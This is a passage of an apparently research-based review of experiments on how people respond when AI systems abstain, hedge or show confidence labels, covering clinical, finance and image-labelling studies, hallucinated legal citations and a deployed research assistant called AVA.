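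### Do people dislike uncertainty or the lack of an answer?

An abstention signals uncertainty and also leaves the person without an answer. Replacing "I don't know" with "probably X, but I'm only 60% sure" could help a lot if people mainly dislike having no answer, but it won't help much if they mainly dislike uncertainty.

Research on human advisers suggests that a missing answer matters more than expressed uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. In most of the studies, participants made a forecast and rated the advice. In others, they chose between two advisers. Participants did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability, or saying that one event was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why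 Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most participants who chose between advisers leaned towards the one whose advice included uncertainty.

In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people used the advice, which is a more direct measure of behaviour than a rating. Participants chose between an adviser's forecast and their own. In all but one study, they chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval (a range of likely values), although not every increase was statistically significant.

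Participants in the 2018 studies did prefer confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure". Chicago Booth also reports that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". So people seem to accept uncertainty about the event, such as a 70% chance of rain, more readily than an adviser's doubt about their own judgement, such as "I'm not sure".

"I don't know" signals low confidence and contains no answer, and the data from Nahar and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two drawbacks. Participants rated the AI's confidence at about 30 out of 100 when it abstained, about 46 points lower than when it gave an answer. Within each type of reply, including abstentions, people who thought the AI was more confident also tended to be more satisfied. Perceived confidence may raise satisfaction, but it is equally possible that people who liked a reply gave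 it higher scores on everything.

Uncertainty was also easier to accept in Gaertig and Simmons's study because participants were forecasting events that nobody could be sure about, so an adviser who admitted this was showing good judgement. Most of the questions that Nahar and colleagues used have settled answers, so a chatbot that is unsure about one of them looks ignorant. Similarly, in Backus and Little's model, admitting ignorance harms an expert's reputation less when the decision maker learns that the question was unanswerable. An AI might therefore lose less favour by abstaining if it can show that the evidence doesn't exist, rather than only that it failed to find it.

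A direct test would give people the same question with a bare abstention, a guess labelled with its probability, or the same guess stated confidently. The result might depend on how high the probability is. In tests by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's forced guesses were mostly wrong, so an honest label would be "this is probably wrong". People may not welcome that label as much as they welcome a forecast of 70%.

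### What ratings can't show

The participants in these experiments didn't need the answers. Nahar and colleagues paid people $2.94 for completing the study, whether or not the AI answered questions such as what happens when you swallow gum. Zheng and colleagues asked people to imagine a reason for each request, and say they couldn't confirm whether participants stayed in the role. In the formula for when to press for a guess, the loss from going without an answer (*a*) and the loss from a wrong one (*c*) were therefore both close to zero. Real users face both losses, which have opposite effects on how they rate an abstention. Someone with an urgent question might find an abstention even more frustrating than a score of 1.23 indicates, while someone who has been harmed by acting on a hallucination might be glad of one.

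Participants also could not leave for another tool. The closest measure is a question about future use, and the answers depend on how researchers ask it. Zheng and colleagues asked after every reply, and a direct refusal cut willingness to use the chatbot again by about three points out of seven. Nahar and colleagues asked once at the end, as part of an overall evaluation that showed no reliable difference between systems. The first result suggests that users would leave, while the second suggests that they would stay. People may be most likely to leave right after an abstention, when another tool is a click away, and an evaluation at the end of a session could easily miss that.

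Most of these experiments also ended just when an abstention might have become useful. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a paper on safety refusals in mental health support, argues for treating refusals as experiences that develop during an interaction. The same applies to abstention, since its value depends on the fallback. Zheng and colleagues tested redirections that offered resources on a related topic, but each exchange ended after one reply, so participants rated an offer they could not take up.

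## Experiments on what people decide after the AI withholds advice

When an AI withholds its advice, someone usually still has to diagnose the patient or label the image. Designers commonly predict how well people and AI will perform together by assuming that this person will decide exactly as they would have without an AI. If the AI handles a share *C* of cases alone with accuracy *A*, and people have accuracy *H* on the rest, overall accuracy is *CA* + (1 − *C*)*H*. Designers often take *H* from past records of people working without AI, but that estimate will be wrong if a notice that the AI has abstained changes how people decide. If the AI abstains on 20% of cases and *H* is ten points lower than estimated, overall accuracy will be two points lower than predicted.

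*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of the assumption. People judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption with clinicians and patients who had acute respiratory failure. Wolczynski and colleagues studied whether people follow the AI's advice on other decisions after it has abstained. The experiments differed in what the AI withheld and what people were told about it.

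| | Camera images | Respiratory failure | Personal finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 198 people recruited online | 259 clinicians | 455 people recruited online |
| What the AI withheld | Predictions on images where its score was inconclusive | Predictions that the researchers knew were mostly wrong | Sound advice, at random |
| Message | "AI model deferred" | "the model defers to you" | "No advice available" |
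| What people learned beforehand | The AI would defer on some images | The AI might or might not think the patient had the condition | The AI advised only when its advice was highly valuable |
| Decision measured | The case the AI withheld | The case the AI withheld | Later cases, with advice |

### A deferral notice can improve accuracy

Bondi and colleagues used an AI that scored each image by how likely it was to contain an animal. It deferred when the score fell within a middle range, which the researchers had chosen by comparing the AI's past accuracy with that of volunteers. Each participant judged 80 of the deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. They didn't know that the AI had deferred on all 80.

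| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56.5% |
| Deferral notice and prediction | About 59% |

The last two figures are inferred from averages in the paper. The deferral notice alone raised accuracy by a statistically significant 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder because they took the notice as a sign that the image was difficult, and they recommend collecting response times to investigate this.

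The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the notice. Participants knew about the AI throughout, so the images with no message were not quite a no-AI baseline. Someone who had seen "AI model deferred" on some images might have assumed that the unmarked ones were easier and looked at them less carefully, which would account for part of the gap. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their results would hold for other datasets or for people with different expertise, although the notice improved accuracy for both wildlife specialists who took the same survey.

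### Clinicians' errors changed even where their accuracy didn't

Jabbour and colleagues had a cleaner baseline, because each clinician assessed three patients before hearing about the AI. The clinicians then assessed six more patients with its help. Patients could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), or none, and the AI scored each condition separately. One group saw every score, while the other saw a deferral notice in place of some scores, always alongside scores for the other conditions.

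The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. They withheld 28, almost all of which were wrong. No real system could choose so well, but this let them study how clinicians respond to abstentions that are almost always justified.

The revised paper, now titled *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, reports diagnostic accuracy on these conditions two or three points lower than the first version did. It also gives more weight to treatment, which clinicians chose separately for each condition.

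| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The rates of missed diagnoses and missed treatments are percentages of the patients who had the condition, while the rates of false diagnoses and unneeded treatments are percentages of those who didn't.

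Clinicians seem to have become less willing to diagnose a condition when the AI deferred on it. They missed more real cases and made fewer false diagnoses, though neither change was statistically significant. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so clinicians did about as well after a deferral as they had without AI, and the usual assumption looks almost right if judged by diagnostic accuracy alone.

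The increase in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was significant. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, about 11 more would go without it. Patients who didn't need the treatment still received it about as often as before. Withholding the AI's wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments those predictions caused, but not the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues argue that in this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

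The increases of 18% and 35% in the first version's abstract are relative. Missed diagnoses rose by seven percentage points, which is 18% of the original 39%, and missed treatments rose by 11 points, which is 35% of the original 31%.

This evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers preregistered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome, and abstention restored it almost fully. The rise in missed treatments is one of several other comparisons, and the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 22–42% without AI and 31–53% after a deferral. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the rise. However, they did not miss more treatments in the later cases for conditions where they saw the AI's predictions, which were mostly correct.

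The deferral notices in the Serengeti experiment could have shifted errors in a similar way. Bondi and colleagues analysed overall accuracy rather than separate rates of missed animals and false sightings, so their analysis would not show a change in the balance between the two types of error.

### What clinicians may have taken the silence to mean

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. One is that clinicians may have read the AI's silence about a condition as evidence that the patient didn't have it. For example, if a tool for finding the causes of respiratory failure gives scores for pneumonia and lung disease but none for heart failure, a busy clinician might assume it found no sign of heart failure.

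The researchers had tried to prevent this misunderstanding. Clinicians in the deferral group couldn't start the AI-assisted cases until they selected the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But selecting it once doesn't show that they remembered it with each patient. Still, the tool displayed low scores for conditions it rated unlikely, so clinicians could see what a negative prediction looked like. That makes it less clear why they would mistake a deferral for one.

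The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia may settle on it as the cause and think less about heart failure, even if they understand what the deferral means.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If clinicians misread the AI's silence, a more explicit message might help, such as "Heart failure not assessed; it may still be present." If the displayed scores distract them, it might work better to ask them to assess every condition before seeing any scores. An experiment could help separate the two explanations by having the AI defer on all three conditions at once. With no scores to distract clinicians, a continued rise in missed treatments would suggest that they were misreading the silence.

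The notice may also have made clinicians less sure of themselves. They rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred on a condition (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without the AI (1.17). This fits Bondi and colleagues' suggestion that people treat a deferral as a sign of difficulty. Someone searching a photograph for animals may respond by looking longer and spot one on the horizon, but a clinician who has already read the whole case may only become more doubtful and then hesitate to treat.

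Experience with decision-support tools could reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but by only two points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced clinicians were older and more likely to be physicians. Profession probably doesn't explain the gap, though, because missed treatments rose by about the same amount among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If people learn what a deferral means by using the system, the risk would be greatest soon after a hospital introduces one that abstains.

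### Showing the guess with a warning

When an AI abstains, designers could show its guess with a notice that it is unreliable instead of showing nothing, as Kompa and colleagues suggest for medical software. People who press an AI for an answer after it abstains often end up with a similar combination of guess and warning. In the Serengeti experiment, participants who saw both the deferral notice and the prediction were about three points less accurate than those who saw only the notice.

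Compared with giving no message, showing only the AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on images where the AI was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points where it was right. If these effects held generally, showing predictions would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 63% of the time. It was right on half of the images in the experiment because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. It was right on about 58% of all the test images on which it deferred, so showing its predictions in ordinary use would probably also have slightly lowered accuracy.

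Bondi and colleagues attribute this imbalance to people and the AI finding the same images difficult. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it and had little to gain from its prediction. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway. Seeing the prediction also increased agreement with the AI more when people were unsure of their own judgement (about 12 percentage points) than when they were confident (about five points).

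The guess an AI withholds would therefore be less useful to the person it advises than its accuracy alone suggests. Chow's rule does not account for the risk that someone who can judge the case themselves will abandon a correct view for a wrong guess. The AI tends to abstain when people are unsure enough to do this.

### Does silence make later advice more persuasive?

People who use an AI repeatedly may become more or less willing to follow it after it has abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues studied this with eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest retirement savings or which credit card to choose. Participants picked one of four or five options, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. Two options in each decision were sound, and whenever the AI gave advice, it supported one of them. Participants never learned whether their choices were good.

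All participants received advice on the first two decisions. Over the next four, the AI withheld advice twice from one group and never from the other. On the last two, the AI recommended a sound option that differed from each participant's first choice. The main measure was how often participants switched to it.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
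| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts were the 115 people who agreed most strongly with three statements about their financial skills, such as "I find it easy to understand financial information." Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on them than on the others. The fall among the others was not statistically significant in the main model, so there is only weak evidence that abstention makes less confident people ignore later advice.

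Acceptance was about 64% across all participants, whether or not the AI had abstained. A company that tested an abstaining system on a similar mix of users and looked only at the average would conclude that abstaining made no difference.

The difference between the groups depended on how much expertise people thought they had. It grew as the researchers raised the score needed to count as an expert, and was no longer significant when they lowered it to include people with more moderate self-ratings. Participants' accuracy on the earlier decisions did not predict how they responded to abstention. The result therefore concerns people who consider themselves experts, and may not apply to professionals whose confidence comes from training.

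Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in the experts' willingness to take advice, rather than raised it much. Wolczynski and colleagues compared how often experts accepted advice after an initial wrong answer, before and after the two groups began to be treated differently. Acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% among experts who always received advice, and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% among those who experienced abstentions. The later gap between the groups was statistically significant, but the first group's decline fell just short of significance, and the analysis used only 182 answers.

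### The cognitive-burden account

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to the effort of dealing with advice. Someone who trusts their own judgement has to reconcile it with each new recommendation, and may eventually stop making the effort. An abstention spares them this work, but it doesn't relieve someone who finds the decision itself difficult, because they still have to solve the problem and now have no advice.

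At the end of the experiment, participants rated how demanding it was to understand the AI, judge when to rely on it and recognise which of its information mattered. Among self-rated experts, this burden averaged 2.64 out of 5 when the AI always advised and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained. Among the other participants, it averaged 2.81 in both groups.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of abstention's effect on acceptance passed through this burden. The calculation had three steps:

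1. They estimated how much abstention reduced the burden that experts reported, which was about half a point.
2. They estimated how much less likely people were to accept advice when they reported a higher burden, allowing for differences such as their initial confidence.
3. They combined the two estimates to find how much the lower burden would raise experts' acceptance. The answer was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 6.2.

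The total increase among experts was 15.1 points, so by this estimate the reduction in burden explains only about a seventh of it. Wolczynski and colleagues nevertheless say that burden explains why experts and others responded differently. They found almost no remaining effect of abstention once their model included burden. But they estimated that effect for all participants together, so a rise among experts could have cancelled out a fall among the others.

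Another problem is that participants rated the burden after making their final decisions, so those who had just rejected the AI's advice may have described it as harder to use. The researchers therefore treat the result as consistent with their explanation but not proof of it.

Experts in the comparison group may also have lost patience because their AI kept contradicting them, rather than because it advised too often. On two decisions where the other group might receive an abstention, this AI recommended the second sound option even to people who had already chosen the first. The comparison group therefore faced about three disagreements over the first six decisions, compared with about one in the abstention group.

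Wolczynski and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Among experts who always received advice, those the AI had disagreed with more often were no less likely to accept its advice at the end. But this group had only 55 people, so the check could easily have missed an effect. A stronger test would include an AI that advises every time and confirms the expert's choice when it is already sound. If experts stayed as receptive to that AI as to one that abstains, the benefit would come from fewer contradictions, and a designer could achieve it without withholding advice.

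### Being heeded more without seeming more reliable

The experiments offer little evidence that an AI gains credibility when it does answer by staying silent when it is unsure. Self-rated experts in the finance experiment followed the AI's advice more often if it had abstained earlier, but their confidence in its final recommendations was about the same whether it had abstained (76 out of 100) or not (78). Nahar and colleagues similarly found that abstaining did not make a system's other answers seem more accurate.

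The study of respiratory failure provides another check on whether deferring makes an AI's remaining predictions more influential, because clinicians in the deferral group still saw its predictions about other conditions. Those predictions were right about 91% of the time. Clinicians made the correct treatment decision on these conditions 83% of the time when the AI deferred on others, and 81% of the time when it showed everything. Both figures were better than the 76% they achieved without AI, but they are too close to suggest that deferring had a large effect. However, Jabbour and colleagues designed their study to examine the withheld conditions, and each clinician saw deferrals in only three cases, so it may have missed a gradual change that would appear over months of use.

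Any gain in influence also has to make up for the help people lose when the AI withholds advice. In the finance experiment, one group lost some advice during four decisions. In those decisions, 83% of its final choices were sound, compared with 91% in the group that always had advice. The table uses the averages from Wolczynski and colleagues to estimate how many sound choices each person made over the last six decisions.

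| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 5.0 of 6 | 5.0 of 6 |
| Everyone else | 5.5 of 6 | 5.1 of 6 |

Experts made better choices at the end, roughly offsetting their earlier losses. The others made, on average, nearly 0.5 fewer sound choices each overall. This is a harsh test of abstention because the AI withheld only good advice. Withholding mainly bad advice would do less harm and might directly improve people's choices.

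Participants had read that the AI would give advice only when its input was highly valuable, but it actually abstained at random. Self-rated experts still became more receptive to its advice than those who always received advice. This did no harm here because every recommendation was sound. With a less reliable AI, the same receptiveness could lead people to accept more wrong answers, and without feedback they would have little chance of noticing that the abstentions were random.

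## Evidence that fluent wrong answers are acted on, and whether hedging helps

Participants in the rating experiments were happier with hallucinations than with abstentions. Clinicians who saw mostly wrong predictions made fewer correct diagnostic decisions than they had alone. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether wrong answers also make people less willing to admit ignorance.

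### Fewer people said "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had an AI. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

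In the first experiment, participants who could send each question to the model answered "I don't know" 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without AI. The second experiment used recorded answers because the live model had failed on about a tenth of requests. Participants answered "I don't know" 3% of the time with AI and 44% without.

The other three experiments also varied whether participants played for money. Participants who played for money gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

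| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth: advice on request, frequent reminders of the payment rule | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth: advice always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
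| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI's wrong answers replaced right answers as well as "I don't know" responses. In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, wrong answers rose from 40% of responses to 87%. About 30 points of that increase came from the fall in "I don't know" and about 17 from the fall in right answers, so some people must have dropped an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the AI's wrong one.

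Participants were also more confident in their answers when they had AI. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, the average when no money was at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Asking for a confidence rating after every question may have encouraged people to guess, which could explain why so few said "I don't know" in that experiment even without AI.

### Money helped a little

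With these payoffs, Chow's rule is to answer only when more than 50% sure. People without AI seem to have moved towards this threshold. In the fourth experiment, money raised their rate of "I don't know" by nine percentage points but barely changed how many questions they got right, so the extra "I don't know" responses mostly replaced wrong answers.

Money also made people with AI more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. But they still said "I don't know" only 8% of the time. These figures imply that they lost about 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about half a cent. Over six questions, the difference is 33 cents, a little less than the £0.30 participants received for taking part.

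Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having an AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people said "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this. Money raised the rate by roughly similar amounts with and without AI, though the rate started far lower with AI. The sums were small, and larger ones might close more of the gap.

### What advice that is wrong by design can show

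If people with a reliable AI said "I don't know" less often, that would not indicate poor judgement, because following good advice is usually sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice wrong to rule out this explanation, and argue that any remaining fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

That argument is only partly convincing, because participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. Someone whose usual chatbot is right about films most of the time could reasonably expect this one to be too, and should then answer. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three were often right, except on the hardest question, which they all failed. The experiments do show that people couldn't tell a bad tool from a good one by reading its answers, and that this rarely stopped them from answering.

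The experiments also can't show whether people are worse off with AI in ordinary use, since that depends on how often the AI is wrong. The fifth experiment allows a rough estimate of how accurate it would need to be. People shown wrong advice, with no money at stake, were right 7% of the time. Suppose that people shown right advice would be right 90% of the time and would say "I don't know" just as rarely. The AI would then need to be right on only about 24% of questions for people to match the 27% they managed alone. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the AI must be right about 45% of the time, and if it does four times as much harm, about 57%. A model that got five of the six film questions right would exceed all three thresholds. But it is untested whether people with a mostly reliable AI say "I don't know" as rarely as these participants did.

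People may learn to distrust an AI that is consistently wrong only if they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. For some people the AI argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. When they weren't told the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

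The AI in that study had instructions to argue its case for up to five minutes, so it was pushier than a chatbot that simply makes a mistake. Still, four wrong answers in a row did not deter people unless someone pointed out the errors.

### Invented citations in court filings

People have relied on wrong AI answers even when more was at stake than the colour of a turtle. Some lawyers have filed legal arguments that cite cases an AI made up, even though they have clients to protect and can be fined for misleading a court.

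The best-known ruling on this is *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023), from a federal court in New York. Lawyers suing the airline Avianca had filed a brief citing court decisions invented by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Proskauer, one of them testified that he had searched for some of the cases and couldn't find them, but thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them either and told the court. The lawyers who had filed the brief stood by it even after Judge Castel questioned whether the cases existed, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty. A failed search is a stronger warning than most chatbots give, and this lawyer dismissed it because he trusted ChatGPT.

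Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases when the *ABA Journal* profiled him in November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), often because they cannot get a lawyer. These people have a lot to lose by going without an answer, and they are poorly placed to check one.

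We can't turn the count into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that draw on retrieved documents. But an unknown number of users notice such errors and remove them before the court rules.

The numerator is incomplete too, because the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It omits fake citations that no one noticed. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes two non-existent authorities in a document from the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England. The court had the document when it decided whether to let the appeal proceed, and nobody noticed the fake authorities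 until later. Managers then reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and, Legal Futures reports, found no similar problems. The review provides a rare known denominator, but it covers only one lawyer, whose work was reviewed because of a mistake.

Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Meanwhile, AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If courts are still catching and reporting fake citations as often as before, the rate of fake citations per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the number of cases. The cases prove that people act on invented answers when a lot is at stake, but they are poor evidence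 of how common this is.

### Answering with a stated doubt

An unsure system can hedge, giving its answer with a statement of doubt, instead of answering confidently or not at all. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment on whether hedging protects people from errors.

Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up anywhere. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

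| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Desire to use the system (of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by nine points, which was statistically significant. Impersonal hedges raised it by less, and that gain could have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who had it were less accurate than people who didn't, and first-person hedges closed a little under half of that gap. However, the analysis that separated cases by whether the AI was right was exploratory.

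The gain came from people checking hedged answers more often, since the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones, compared with 93% of the time for people with no AI.

Of the 186 participants who saw the hedges, 102 took them as intended, as a sign that the system had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought instead that it was avoiding liability, or that its makers had restricted what it could say about medicine. Someone who reads a hedge that way may treat it as a formality and follow the answer anyway.

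### Confidence labels work only as well as they track the truth

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system's stated confidence is misleading. Its 184 participants tried 20 logic puzzles with five options each. They answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, about twice as often as people working alone in an earlier pilot.

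The confidence label matched the advice on eight puzzles, where it was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched, but by only two when the label was misleading.

The confidence labels influenced people whether the AI was right or wrong. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they were more likely to give up their answer if the AI's was labeled high confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they usually switched if its answer was labeled high confidence and usually didn't if it was labeled low confidence. Hedging a correct answer can therefore do harm by leaving people with their own mistake.

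The 20-point gain is close to the best a label could do, because the "calibrated" labels in this experiment were never wrong. Calibration normally means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so even a well-calibrated system gets some confident answers wrong. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap between 20 and two points. All the advice carried a label, so the experiment can't show how much better or worse people would have done without one.

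In a much larger experiment, labels made very little difference. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Each answer had a confidence label or percentage, source icons, sources combined with confident or doubtful wording, or none of these. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, both above the midpoint of 3.

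Whether the answer was correct mattered just as little at this stage. Correct answers scored 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, even though one incorrect answer recommended a starting dose five times too high. After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of indicator no longer had a reliable effect.

A hedge is meant to help people who don't yet know the answer, so the result after the reveal doesn't prove that hedges don't work. The small effect before the reveal is more discouraging. Even so, participants had nothing to decide, no answer of their own and no reason to look further. People in the other two experiments had an alternative to the AI's answer, either their own first attempt or a web search, and their decisions changed more than these ratings did.

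Labels can also be hard to interpret. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. A label meant to make people more careful could therefore make some users less careful with answers marked "high".

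### A hedge or no answer

The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues roughly suggests when a hedged guess is better than an abstention, if the group without AI stands in for people whose AI has abstained. Weighting each group's accuracy by how often the AI is right gives the following estimates.

| Chance that the AI's answer is right | Plain answer | First-person hedge | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
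| 20% | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| 50% | 61% | 69% | 71% |
| 80% | 77% | 82% | 75% |

An unhedged answer is better than no answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The threshold is about 58% with a first-person hedge and about 70% with an impersonal one. GPT-5 mini's forced guesses were right 20% to 36% of the time in the tests described earlier, well below all three thresholds. For guesses that poor, a hedge recovers only about half of what people lose by seeing an unhedged answer.

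These estimates rest on eight questions and on answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023. They could understate the benefit of hedging, because only a random half of the answers in the hedged groups carried a hedge. A system that hedged mainly when it was wrong should do better. The estimates could also overstate the benefit of abstention. The people without AI had never seen an abstention notice, and such a notice led clinicians to miss more treatments. The people without AI could also search the web, and someone with no other source would gain less from an AI that abstained.

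People without AI finished each question about half a minute faster than people who saw hedged answers, perhaps because they had no AI answer to read and consider. Hedging also had a drawback for developers. The first-person hedge, which protected people best, made them less keen to use the system, and participants in the puzzle experiment rated low-confidence advice as the least useful. Impersonal hedges didn't put people off using the system, but they didn't reliably protect them.

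Hedges therefore have some effect on people's decisions, but they are a weaker safeguard than abstentions. Hedging suits guesses that are more likely right than wrong, especially when users can check them. Withholding a guess is safer when it is probably wrong and the user can get help elsewhere. To choose between the two, a system must be able to estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. Otherwise it will hedge good answers and state bad ones confidently, and the puzzle experiment suggests that people will believe the confidence or doubt it expresses.

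## What happened when abstaining systems were deployed

Participants in most of these experiments lost nothing when the AI abstained, and many had no other source to consult. People at work may have a report due or a patient waiting, and another tool they can use instead. Two field studies followed people in that position, one of policy researchers who used an assistant called AVA and the other of nurses in Thailand who used software that reads eye scans.

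### How AVA decides to abstain

AVA (short for AI + Verified Analysis), the research assistant that Karnatak and colleagues studied, drafts an answer from its library of World Bank reports before determining whether to show it:

1. Search agents collect relevant passages, and a language model drafts an answer that ties each claim to a passage.
2. A separate checking model goes through the draft and compares each claim with its passages.
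3. The checking model gives the draft two scores: the share of claims that the passages directly support, and how well independent sources agree.
4. If either score is below a fixed threshold, or the evidence is too thin for a full explanation, AVA withholds the draft and replies "I don't know".

When AVA abstains, it gives a short reason, suggests ways to reword the question and offers related topics on which the library has better evidence. If sources contradict each other, it may explain the conflict instead of abstaining.

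AVA checks whether reports in its library support a draft, rather than applying a threshold to the model's own confidence, so it can withhold a true answer that no report supports. This counts as a false abstention, even though AVA is working as designed. Karnatak and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so we can't tell how many correct answers users missed.

### Abstentions fell when the library grew

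More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in the trial, over 95% of them from outside the World Bank. AVA opened to a small group on 12 May 2025, and on 26 May to everyone the researchers had selected for early access. Its library then held about 50 reports, and AVA abstained on 40% to 70% of questions. On 9 July the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports. The abstention rate fell below 10% and stayed there until the study ended on 31 August.

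The team left the threshold unchanged and used the questions AVA couldn't answer to identify what the library lacked. Lowering the threshold would have reduced abstentions more quickly, but it would also have let more unsupported answers through. This approach works when abstentions come from missing documents. It would help less with a system that abstains because a question is hard or because nobody has done the research.

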